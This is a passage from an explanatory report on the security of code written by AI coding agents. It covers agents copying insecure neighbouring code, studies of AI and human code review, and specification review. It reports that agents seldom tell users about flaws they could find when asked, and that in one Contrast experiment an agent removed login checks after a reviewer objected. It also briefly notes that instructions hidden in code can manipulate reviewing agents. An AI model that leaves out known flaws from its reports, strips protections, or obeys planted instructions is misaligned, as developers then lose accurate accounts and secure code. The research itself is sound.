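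In backend work, the warning about existing bugs brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the request to follow the style. Apparently the warning makes agents rely less on existing code of any quality, whereas a developer wants them to reject only the bad parts.

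The general reminder asked the agent to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C/C++ code in 100% of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure. Although 68% is much better than the 42% without the one-sentence reminder, the agent still failed to write secure code in nearly a third of its attempts at tasks it could clearly do well.

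### Agents reviewing their own flaws

The researchers then took three of the agents that had reproduced a memory error beside insecure code and continued each one's finished session in two copies. They asked the agent in one copy to review its implementation and report any bugs, and in the other to explain why it had written the code that way.

| Model | Identified the flaw in review | Attributed the choice to similar flawed code |
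|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

The samples are small, and the percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with 33 implementations each. But the researchers scored strictly. They counted a review only if it identified the specific bug, not if it gave a general warning or found a different bug.

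Unless asked such a question, the agents hardly ever mentioned the problem. Opus 5.5 warned the user in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A developer who reads only the agent's summary will therefore almost never learn of a flaw that the same agent could often have found if asked.

Sun and colleagues suggest that harnesses could add a review step after the agent has written the code. Their test measured recall, the share of real flaws found, but not the rate of false alarms, because they did not ask for reviews of secure implementations. A company would need both to judge the suggestion. The question "Does it contain any bugs?" also makes the model more likely to report some. An agent that lists five suspected bugs in every piece of code could reach a recall of 70% and still waste most of a developer's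 time.

### Why the comparison is better evidence than the explanation

The comparison of repositories is good evidence that insecure code already in a repository causes agents to write insecure code. The task, the prompt and the location of the new code were the same, and the researchers decided whether the similar existing code was safe, so only that difference or chance could produce the 35-point gap. The models may have seen these public projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs, but failed because the test machines had no network access. Familiarity with the projects could shift the scores for both versions, but it doesn't explain why the scores differ between them.

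An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it afterwards from a conversation that shows the agent reading the similar code shortly before the edit. "I followed the MyEID function" is therefore a plausible answer even if the agent would have left out the length check anyway. The explanations agree with the experiment, which makes them more believable as a group, but without the experiment nobody could have told whether they were right.

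The experiment can't identify the cause of an individual flaw either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 of its 100 attempts beside insecure code and 9 beside secure code. About 49 of the 58 failures would probably not have happened in the secure repository, but there is no way to tell them from the nine or so that would have happened anyway. Likewise, an investigator with one flawed commit can't tell whether the neighbouring code caused the flaw. If the company still has the prompt and the old version of the repository, the investigator could repeat the experiment on a small scale by running the task several times with the neighbouring flaw in place and several times with it fixed.

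### Protections that nobody asked for

Ong and Vikati (2026) tested what agents do when the prompt leaves security choices open in a new application, where there is no existing insecure code to copy. They published the test, *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, in April under the name Amplifying.

Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) each built the same web application six times, three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework. In each of the 12 sessions, the agent received six prompts in a row, for login, file uploads, search, administration, signed messages from an outside service, and settings for public use. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

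The prompts were not silent on security. They required, for instance, that users see only their own data and that the application accept only CSV and JSON files. But they didn't specify how to store passwords or whether to limit login attempts. Of the 33 exploit tests that Ong and Vikati ran on the finished code, 25 checked stated requirements and eight checked protections that no prompt had mentioned:

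| Unrequested protection | Sessions that had it |
|---|---|
| Strangers can't find out who has an account | 12 of 12 |
| Users can't reach files outside the intended folder | 12 of 12 |
| The search handles a negative page number | 12 of 12 |
| The application rejects "a" as a password | 3 of 12 |
| The application slows down repeated failed logins | 0 of 12 |
| Three separate headers that make browsers apply stricter rules | 0 of 12 for each |

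Each agent was also consistent in how it protected passwords. A safe application stores a slow hash of each password rather than the password itself. Claude Code always used the add-on library bcrypt for this, while Codex always used functions built into Python or Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Both choices are acceptable. More worryingly, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens in two of its six sessions, and a reviewer has to check such code line by line. The Python version compared signatures in a way that could, in theory, reveal them through tiny differences in timing.

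Amplifying's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), a slide version of the report, calls the agents "literal" and attributes the security gaps mostly to the prompts. The scores for each session only partly support that. Converted into counts of failed tests, they look like this:

| Framework | Stated requirements failed | Unrequested protections missing |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 9 of 150 (6%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
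| Next.js | 39 of 150 (26%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |

Agents were far more likely to leave out a protection that nobody had requested than one the prompt had asked for. But 48 of the 105 failures involved something the prompt had asked for, as did most of the failures on Next.js. For example, in two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code wrote an upload function that accepted `.exe` files, although the prompt told it to reject everything except CSV and JSON.

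Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to built-in features, such as the automatic checks that FastAPI and the libraries usually used with it run on uploads and other input. All six Next.js applications also failed a functional check in their data, so some of those 39 failures may come from broken features.

The scores are not precise enough to rank the agents. On FastAPI, Claude Code passed 24 of the 25 tests of stated requirements and Codex passed 23. In one place, the report attributes the difference to the format of Codex's password hashes, but in another it states that these hashes pass the test. On Next.js, Claude Code's score varied between 60% and 92% with identical prompts.

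Static analysis found nothing in any of the 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati ran Semgrep, a similar tool called Bandit, and two tools that look for known vulnerabilities in added packages. The failures in the table appeared only when someone attacked the running application. Manual checks of the FastAPI applications also showed that both agents had left a complete technical description of the application at a public address, where an attacker could use it to plan an attack.

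The test doesn't show that the prompt was the cause, because the protections it asked for were different from the ones it left unstated. The agents might have failed to limit login attempts even if asked to. A proper comparison would give agents the same task with and without the requirement. The general security reminder in the ETH Zurich study comes close to this. In the backend tasks without neighbours, the reminder was the only change to the prompt, and all three agents wrote substantially more secure code with it. So agents leave out protections they can build, partly because nobody asks for them.

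### Requirements that are written nowhere

A security reminder can't give an agent facts it doesn't have. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports on a test in which Theori, which sells automated security testing, had agents build 28 applications with five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Injection flaws, in which the application treats a visitor's input as a command, were rare. The most common flaws, at 21% of the findings, were ways to overload the application, such as requesting an unlimited number of results at once.

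Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, points out that an agent can prevent an overload only if it knows how many requests the service should handle or how large an upload may be, and the code often doesn't contain that number. The agent could then choose a cautious limit or ask the developer. In the Ong and Vikati test, no session limited failed logins, which is the same kind of omission. According to the slides, many companies set such limits in a gateway in front of the application, so a reviewer who sees only the repository can't tell whether a limit missing from the code exists there.

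### DryRun's 30 pull requests

DryRun Security (2026) announced in March that 26 of 30 pull requests by coding agents (87%) had introduced at least one vulnerability. The company sells code scanning and found the flaws with its own product. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have superseded all three. Each agent built a web application for tracking a family's allergies and a browser racing game, one feature per pull request. The specifications contained no security guidance.

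The 87% is hard to interpret because the press release gives no false alarm rate and the study had no human developers doing the same tasks. A scanner's raw output can shrink considerably when checked. Theori's platform reported 8,827 detections, and 434 remained after the company removed duplicates and confirmed the rest with working exploits. DryRun's product may be more accurate, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish that.

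DryRun's total of 143 security issues covers all 38 scans, so it probably includes many flaws more than once, and some that no agent wrote. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the web application already had nine issues before the agents started. The scans of the six finished applications found 53.

The racing game uses ordinary web requests for some functions and a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) for others. All three agents wrote code that checks whether the sender of an ordinary request is logged in, but none applied it to the WebSocket. Every repository also contained code to limit the number of requests, but no agent had connected it to the application.

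The agents evidently thought of the protection, so a missing line in the prompt doesn't fully explain these flaws. A negative test that sends too many requests, or tries to connect to the game without logging in, would reveal the problem. Theori found such gaps become more common in larger applications. Access-control flaws made up 11% of the findings in its small applications and 28% in a large one that agents had rewritten from older code. In the large application, the same rule has to hold in hundreds of places.

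According to DryRun's headline, Claude left the most unresolved serious flaws. But each agent apparently built each application only once, and identical Claude Code sessions varied widely in the Amplifying test, so a second attempt could have produced a different ranking.

The study is more useful on how early choices persist. Help Net Security reports that most of the serious flaws in the finished versions of the game came from design decisions in the third pull request, which added player accounts and saved games. Claude Code's finished version also still had two flaws from earlier pull requests. The first pull request let anyone use a destructive function without logging in, and the second let players reach other people's data by changing an identifier, much like the flaw at Sygnia's client.

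DryRun, which sells pull request scanning, recommends scanning every pull request. The ETH Zurich results give a better reason to deal with such flaws early. If an agent models new code on existing code, a function without a login check in the first pull request can lead it to omit the check in later ones. Sun and colleagues tested only one such step and did not follow a project over months, but they advise developers to fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work in the same repository.

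## How often code review finds the flaw

When a team catches a flaw early, it is usually in code review, where a colleague or a model reads a proposed change before it is merged into the main code. Researchers have measured AI reviewers fairly precisely, though on past changes to well-known projects. The evidence on human reviewers is less precise and mostly covers how long they took and what they let through.

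### 265 changes that each introduced a vulnerability

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a test of AI reviewers on 265 real changes from the history of nine open-source projects. The projects include Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL, and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who checked agents' work reports.)

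Earlier tests mostly created a vulnerable change by undoing a later fix, so the reviewer received a change centred on the faulty lines. SecPRBench uses the original change that introduced the flaw, including its unrelated edits. The median change affects 173 lines in four files. The reviewer receives the diff (the list of added and removed lines), the accompanying message, and the project's complete code at that time. It has no access to the project's history or the web, and no hint about the flaw.

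Public records usually name the change that fixed a vulnerability, not the one that introduced it. An AI agent therefore traced the code back to a likely culprit, and the researchers checked the result. In most cases they took an input that triggers the flaw and ran it on three versions of the program:

1. Before the change, the program must not fail in this way.
2. With the change, it must fail.
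3. With the change and the later fix, it must not fail.

Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, which include timing errors that a test run may not trigger.

### The right line with the wrong explanation

A reviewer gets credit only for explaining the root cause: what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which safety condition the code violates.

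One of the cases involved Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs in a sandbox. These programs can have their own tables and can also import tables. A change to Wasmtime altered the function that fills a table to take a number that counted only the program's own tables. One caller, in code outside the diff, still passed a number that included the imported tables.

Suppose a program imports two tables and has two of its own, and the numbering starts at 0. The caller passes the number 1 to fill the second imported table. The function treats 1 as the program's own second table and fills that instead.

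A reviewer who warns that the number may be out of range has found the right line but gets no credit. A developer who believed the warning would add a range check, but the number 1 would pass it because an own table with that number exists.

No program can grade such explanations, so Claude Opus 5.5 graded them. It first wrote down three to six criteria for the flaw, then looked for a finding that met them, and then confirmed that the flaw was still present in the code. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers under test, which is a weakness. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same reports, the two judges agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings, and Opus's own results differed on only seven of the 265 code changes. Both judges come from Anthropic, so they may share some errors. The researchers also read 50 gradings themselves. They agreed with the judges in all 25 cases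 where the two judges had agreed, and with Opus in 21 of the 25 cases where the judges had disagreed.

### Eight models and 23 flaws that none of them found

| Model | Flaws found | Recall | Findings per review | Estimated cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 | 20.8 |
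| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 147 | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance, since each model reviewed each change only once. Each of the four found about half of the hard flaws, meaning those that only one to three of the other models found. None of the remaining models found more than 19% of such flaws.

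Recall has risen quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A year earlier, Amro and Alalfi (2025) reported in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed even injection flaws and mostly commented on style and typing errors. The two studies used different samples, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but a company should not rely on test results from last year's models.

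Together, the eight models found 242 flaws and missed 23. Thirteen of the missed flaws were logic errors, in which the program handles memory properly but makes a wrong decision. On average, the models found 51.5% of logic errors and 73.1% of memory errors. They also did worse on flaws that involved more of the code, finding 69.6% of those a reviewer could explain from a single file but only 38.5% of those that required five or more files.

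Most misses were wrong diagnoses. In 68% of misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. In 22% it reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. Finding the right file is easy in this test because the diff nearly always includes it.

In one case, a nine-line change to the download program curl left a request pointing to memory that curl would release when the connection closed. Every model reported a problem in that file. Four called it a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory, and the three GPT models called it a logic bug. A developer trying to fix a leak would look for memory to release, but the flaw here is that curl releases the memory too early.

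Counting a report that flags the right function but describes the wrong flaw as a miss is fair if another agent will fix whatever the reviewer describes. A developer who investigates the report may still find the real flaw, so recall would be somewhat higher for a team that investigates carefully.

### Two security harnesses with opposite effects

The researchers also ran two of the models in security-review harnesses, OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Defending Code. The costs are means for GPT-5.6 Sol and medians for Opus 5.5. The Opus figures cover the 260 changes that the Anthropic harness completed.

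| Model and harness | Recall | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 |

Codex Security lowered recall mainly because it more often reported nothing. That may be a sensible choice for a product that reviews every change in a company, where most changes contain no vulnerability and each false alarm takes up somebody's time. SecPRBench can't show whether it is, because every change in the benchmark has a flaw.

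Defending Code found a net 20 more flaws than the same model in Claude Code, including six that no model had found in an ordinary harness. But it also produced about 1,530 more findings over the 260 changes, or about 77 for each additional flaw. Some of the extra findings may be duplicates or other real bugs. The reports that contained those six flaws had between 14 and 32 findings each, and a developer who reads only the first few could easily miss the important one.

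### Reviews of the repaired code

Each reviewer also examined a version of every change that included the later fix. The judge never recorded the original flaw as found in these versions, but the grading almost guarantees that result. The judge gives credit only if the flaw is still in the code, so a reviewer that wrongly reported the repaired flaw would also have received a "no". The result therefore doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

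Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85% of the repaired changes, and GLM 5.3 did so in 97%. Nobody checked whether these problems were real. All but one model reported fewer problems than before the fix, so the reports do depend on the code, but the drop was small. For Opus 5.5, the average fell from 2.6 problems to 2.2.

These reviews also show that grading by location would be misleading. If a finding in the right file had been enough for credit, the models would have been credited with finding the flaw in 75% of the repaired changes, which no longer contained it. Under the strict grading, the models found the flaw in an average of 63% of the flawed changes.

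### What SecPRBench leaves out

All nine projects are systems software in C, C++ or Rust, and none is a web application. Nearly half of the flaws are memory errors, which rarely occur in Python or JavaScript, the languages agents used in several of the experiments on insecure choices. SecPRBench also includes only flaws that were later discovered, published and fixed. It therefore doesn't measure how often a reviewer would notice a coding agent's insecure design, such as a password-reset link that takes its address from the Host header.

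The logic errors are probably the closest equivalent, and the models did worst on them among the larger groups of flaws. But even with logic errors, a reviewer can usually work out the correct behaviour from the rest of the program. Sygnia's client had apparently not written down the requirement that applicants prove their identity, although a model did find that flaw when someone asked about trust boundaries.

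*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is closer to this problem, though it isn't a security test. Ten models reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations that the same models had written. In each pair, one implementation was correct and the other rested on a wrong assumption. Seven lenient reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer both accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in more than 19% of the pairs. If the study had included only wrong implementations, the strict reviewers' recall would have looked respectable. The reviewers might have done better with more information, but reviewers often lack it in practice too.

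### What human reviewers let through

Most of the evidence on human review comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Four of the five studies below use it, so those four aren't independent. The agents in them date from 2025 or earlier.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. The dataset has review records for 51.2% of the pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but for only 5.4% of those by Codex. A developer may read the agent's code before opening the pull request, so a missing record does not prove that nobody reviewed it. But for most of these changes, outsiders can't tell whether anyone read the code.

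Kraishan searched 8,933 of the pull requests for text patterns typical of eight kinds of vulnerability, and found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. None of the eight kinds was significantly more common in the agents' combined code than in the human code, and passwords written into the code were less common (0.9% against 2.2%). Claude Code had a higher overall rate, 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the other agents'.

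*SWE-chat* (2026), which is based on developers' real sessions with agents, reports by contrast that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced vulnerabilities, as detected by Semgrep, at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone. The two studies use different scanners and count different things. Kraishan also studied pull requests to popular projects, where contributors had to convince maintainers and so may have chosen easier tasks or cleaned up the code first. Neither study confirmed that its matches were exploitable, and neither could have detected a missing identity check, because there is no text pattern to match.

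Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied how maintainers handled 1,293 pull requests in which agents did security work, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for these pull requests and about seven minutes for the agents' other pull requests. The security pull requests also received more than twice as many comments. Maintainers merged (accepted) 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the others.

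Much of this gap comes from size, which the researchers measured by the length of the description:

| Length of description | Security work merged | Other work merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three quarters of the security pull requests fall into the longest group. If the other pull requests had the same mix of lengths, maintainers would have merged about 66% of them, and the gap would shrink from 15.8 points to under five. In the same repositories, maintainers merged 79.2% of security pull requests written by people, and Siddiq and colleagues interpret the difference as extra caution towards agents. That comparison doesn't adjust for size, so the extra caution may be smaller than the difference suggests.

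More comments and slower decisions are signs of effort, but they don't show whether reviewers found any flaws. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer by scanning the code before and after each of 675 security-related pull requests with Semgrep. In 104 of them (15.4%), the agent's change caused at least one new alert. From their figures for each agent, one can calculate how the maintainers decided:

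- merged: 51 of 354 had new alerts (14.4%)
- closed without merging: 29 of 219 (13.2%)
- still open: 24 of 102 (23.5%)

Maintainers accepted pull requests with alerts about as readily as those without. Some of the alerts were surely harmless, and more than a third concerned slow text-matching expressions, so maintainers may often have been right to ignore them. Still, the similar acceptance rates suggest that review doesn't reliably remove even the flaws that a free scanner detects. Rabbi and colleagues add that maintainers often reject pull requests with alerts for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests.

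Leaked passwords and access keys should be the easiest flaws for a reviewer to find, since most are visible in a single line. *Trust but Verify?*, a conference poster by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, reports 74 genuine secrets in agents' pull requests, about two thirds of them introduced by people. For 60 of the 74 (81.1%), neither a person nor a program raised a warning before the code was integrated into the project. In the poster's chart, automated tools account for all 14 warnings. The chart labels the other 60 secrets "silently removed", which could mean that somebody noticed some of them and deleted them without comment. If so, review caught more than the 81.1% figure suggests, although a key that has been public is unsafe even after it is deleted.

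### No experiment on people and design flaws

These field studies have no list of the flaws actually in the code, so they can't measure what share of those flaws human reviewers find. Measuring that would take a controlled experiment in which people review a mix of sound agent-written changes and ones with known design flaws. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest controlled experiments tested people writing code with an AI assistant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and steered it more introduced fewer vulnerabilities. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), more participants produced a working OAuth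 login with Copilot than without it. Misplaced confidence could plausibly affect reviewers too, but reviewing is a different task, and neither experiment tested it.

The remaining evidence consists of individual cases. Intruder's penetration tester missed the honeypot's flaw after a brief look, and Cloudflare's library passed a review by security experts even though it didn't check the redirect address. Both cases became known because the review failed. People rarely write about flaws that reviewers catch, so such cases can't show how often experts succeed.

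### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that mandatory human review has become redundant for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a study at Microsoft concluded that it rarely finds deep bugs. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. He argues that as the queue grows, reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so their approval offers little assurance. He wants an independent agent to review each change, with people involved only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

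The field studies support Monperrus's criticism of human review better than his proposal to replace it with agents. They suggest that maintainers let many detectable problems through. His evidence for the ability of agents comes largely from SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can repair a problem that someone has already described. Finding a problem that nobody has described is a different task, and SecPRBench is better evidence for it. The best models' recall of about 75% at a cost of $0.44 to $4.99 is impressive, and no comparable figure has been published for human reviewers. But nobody has measured the models' recall on design flaws, so this evidence doesn't show whether a team that replaced its reviewers with agents would catch more of those flaws or fewer.

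In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by the same model overlapped in only 52.2% of their findings. This conflicts with Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. The variation can be useful to a team that runs several reviews, but an approval from a single run is weaker evidence than he implies.

The most serious objection is that the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the code's author. A model that doesn't account for the Host header when it writes the reset link may not account for it when it reviews the link either. Monperrus raises this objection himself, and suggests using specialised security models for security reviews and requiring several independent agents to agree. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) raises the same objection to reviewers that use the same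 model as the author.

Evidence for shared blind spots across companies comes from the 23 flaws that all eight models missed. If their misses were independent, one could multiply the eight miss rates to get the chance that all of them miss the same flaw:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.0002

If the models' misses were independent, all the models would be expected to miss about 0.05 of the 265 flaws, but they all missed 23. The models come from five companies, so choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't make its misses independent. The calculation doesn't show why the misses overlap. Some flaws may be hard for anyone, including people, and Yang and colleagues also mention strict grading criteria and shared training data as possible reasons. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites a comparison of over 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models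 that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

Combining reviewers still helps. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 89.8% of the flaws in SecPRBench, compared with 78.1% for the best of them alone. Adding the other five models raised the total by only four flaws. These totals count a flaw as found if any model reports it. Monperrus's rule requires all reviewers to approve a change, so a single objection would block it. That would give the same recall, but any reviewer's false alarm would also block a change.

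A model can also find flaws when it reviews its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own code when asked to look for them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex review their own draft solutions to programming problems, and the results went in opposite directions for the two models. The paper's explanation is that a review adds less if the model has already checked its work carefully while writing.

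A human reviewer isn't always independent of the agent, though the argument about blind spots often assumes so. The developer who typed "add password reset to this web app" often also approves the result, and may have left a requirement out of the prompt because they never thought of it. A colleague who sees only the prompt and the diff has little to remind them of that requirement. A person or model with a different source of knowledge, such as a list of known attacks or experience with the company's servers, is more likely to notice the gap.

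An attacker can manipulate a reviewing agent, but largely not a person, by hiding instructions in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this. He also leaves several kinds of change to people, including unusual architecture, regulated code and "changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". This last exception is broader than it sounds, since it covers the rule that applicants must prove their identity, the missing proxy in front of Intruder's honeypot, and the number of requests that a service should allow. To apply it, somebody has to realise that a requirement is missing, and the agent may not.

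### The diff, the specification and the running application

Reviewers usually read the diff, but a team can also review the specification before anyone writes code, or attack the finished application. The three methods reveal different flaws:

| Flaw | In the diff | In the specification | In the running application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset link uses the Host header | Visible to a reviewer who knows the attack | Nothing states where the address comes from | A false header produces a link to the wrong site, unless the server rejects it |
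| Applicant's identifier works as a password | A line is missing | Nothing states how applicants prove who they are | Another applicant's request succeeds |
| Wasmtime caller passes the wrong table number | The faulty caller is outside the diff | Invisible, since the intended behaviour is right | A suitable program fills the wrong table |

For *Too Many Cooks*, Contrast Security, which sells application security software, had a panel of four AI reviewers read six specifications for trust, access control, architecture and data handling. The panel flagged all four specifications that had deliberate design flaws, but it also found problems in the two that were meant to be secure. One of those two specified a method for signing login tokens but didn't require the server to reject tokens that used any other method. This could allow a known attack in which the attacker changes the signing method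 listed in the token and the server accepts it.

Contrast counts the extra findings as a success, and the one it describes is a real gap. But the test used only six specifications, the company designed the flaws itself, and the panel raised problems in every document. A panel that always finds something would also have flagged all four flawed specifications. The method looks promising, but the test doesn't give a useful recall or false alarm rate.

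A second experiment in the same article shows how an unreviewed gap in a specification can lead to insecure code. Contrast had an agent write an administrative function that deletes database records, and several AI reviewers examined the code in rounds. The first draft let anyone call the function. After the security reviewers objected, the agent added checks for login and administrator rights. The product reviewer then listed these checks as a serious problem because the specification did not require them. The agent received all the complaints in one list with equal weight, and in the last round it removed the checks.

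The product reviewer had followed its instructions. If the specification had included the line "only administrators may delete records", the reviewer would have defended the check instead of arguing against it. Contrast recommends that no other reviewer be allowed to overrule a security finding, and that a person decide if the reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. Both rules seem sensible, though the company observed the failure once and doesn't report how often it happens.

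Even a careful specification can omit something that may only be revealed by running the software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) used coding agents to write security software along with mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange between the two computers, but the first encrypted message failed when the software had to communicate with OpenSSH, the most common implementation. The proofs missed the error because nobody had specified the order of the fields. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which also has agents prove their code correct, names the integrity of the specifications as part of the weaker link in its approach.

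The SSH error was easy to notice because the software stopped working. An insecure reset link works normally for honest users, so running the application reveals the flaw only if someone sends a false Host header.

Contrast advises a team with time for only one review to spend it on the specification. This is reasonable for design flaws, because a missing requirement is easiest to add before any code depends on it. But the agent may still ignore the requirement, as Claude did with Cloudflare's encryption key, and a review of the specification can't reveal that. If the reviewers turn each requirement they add into a negative test, they can also check whether the running application meets it.
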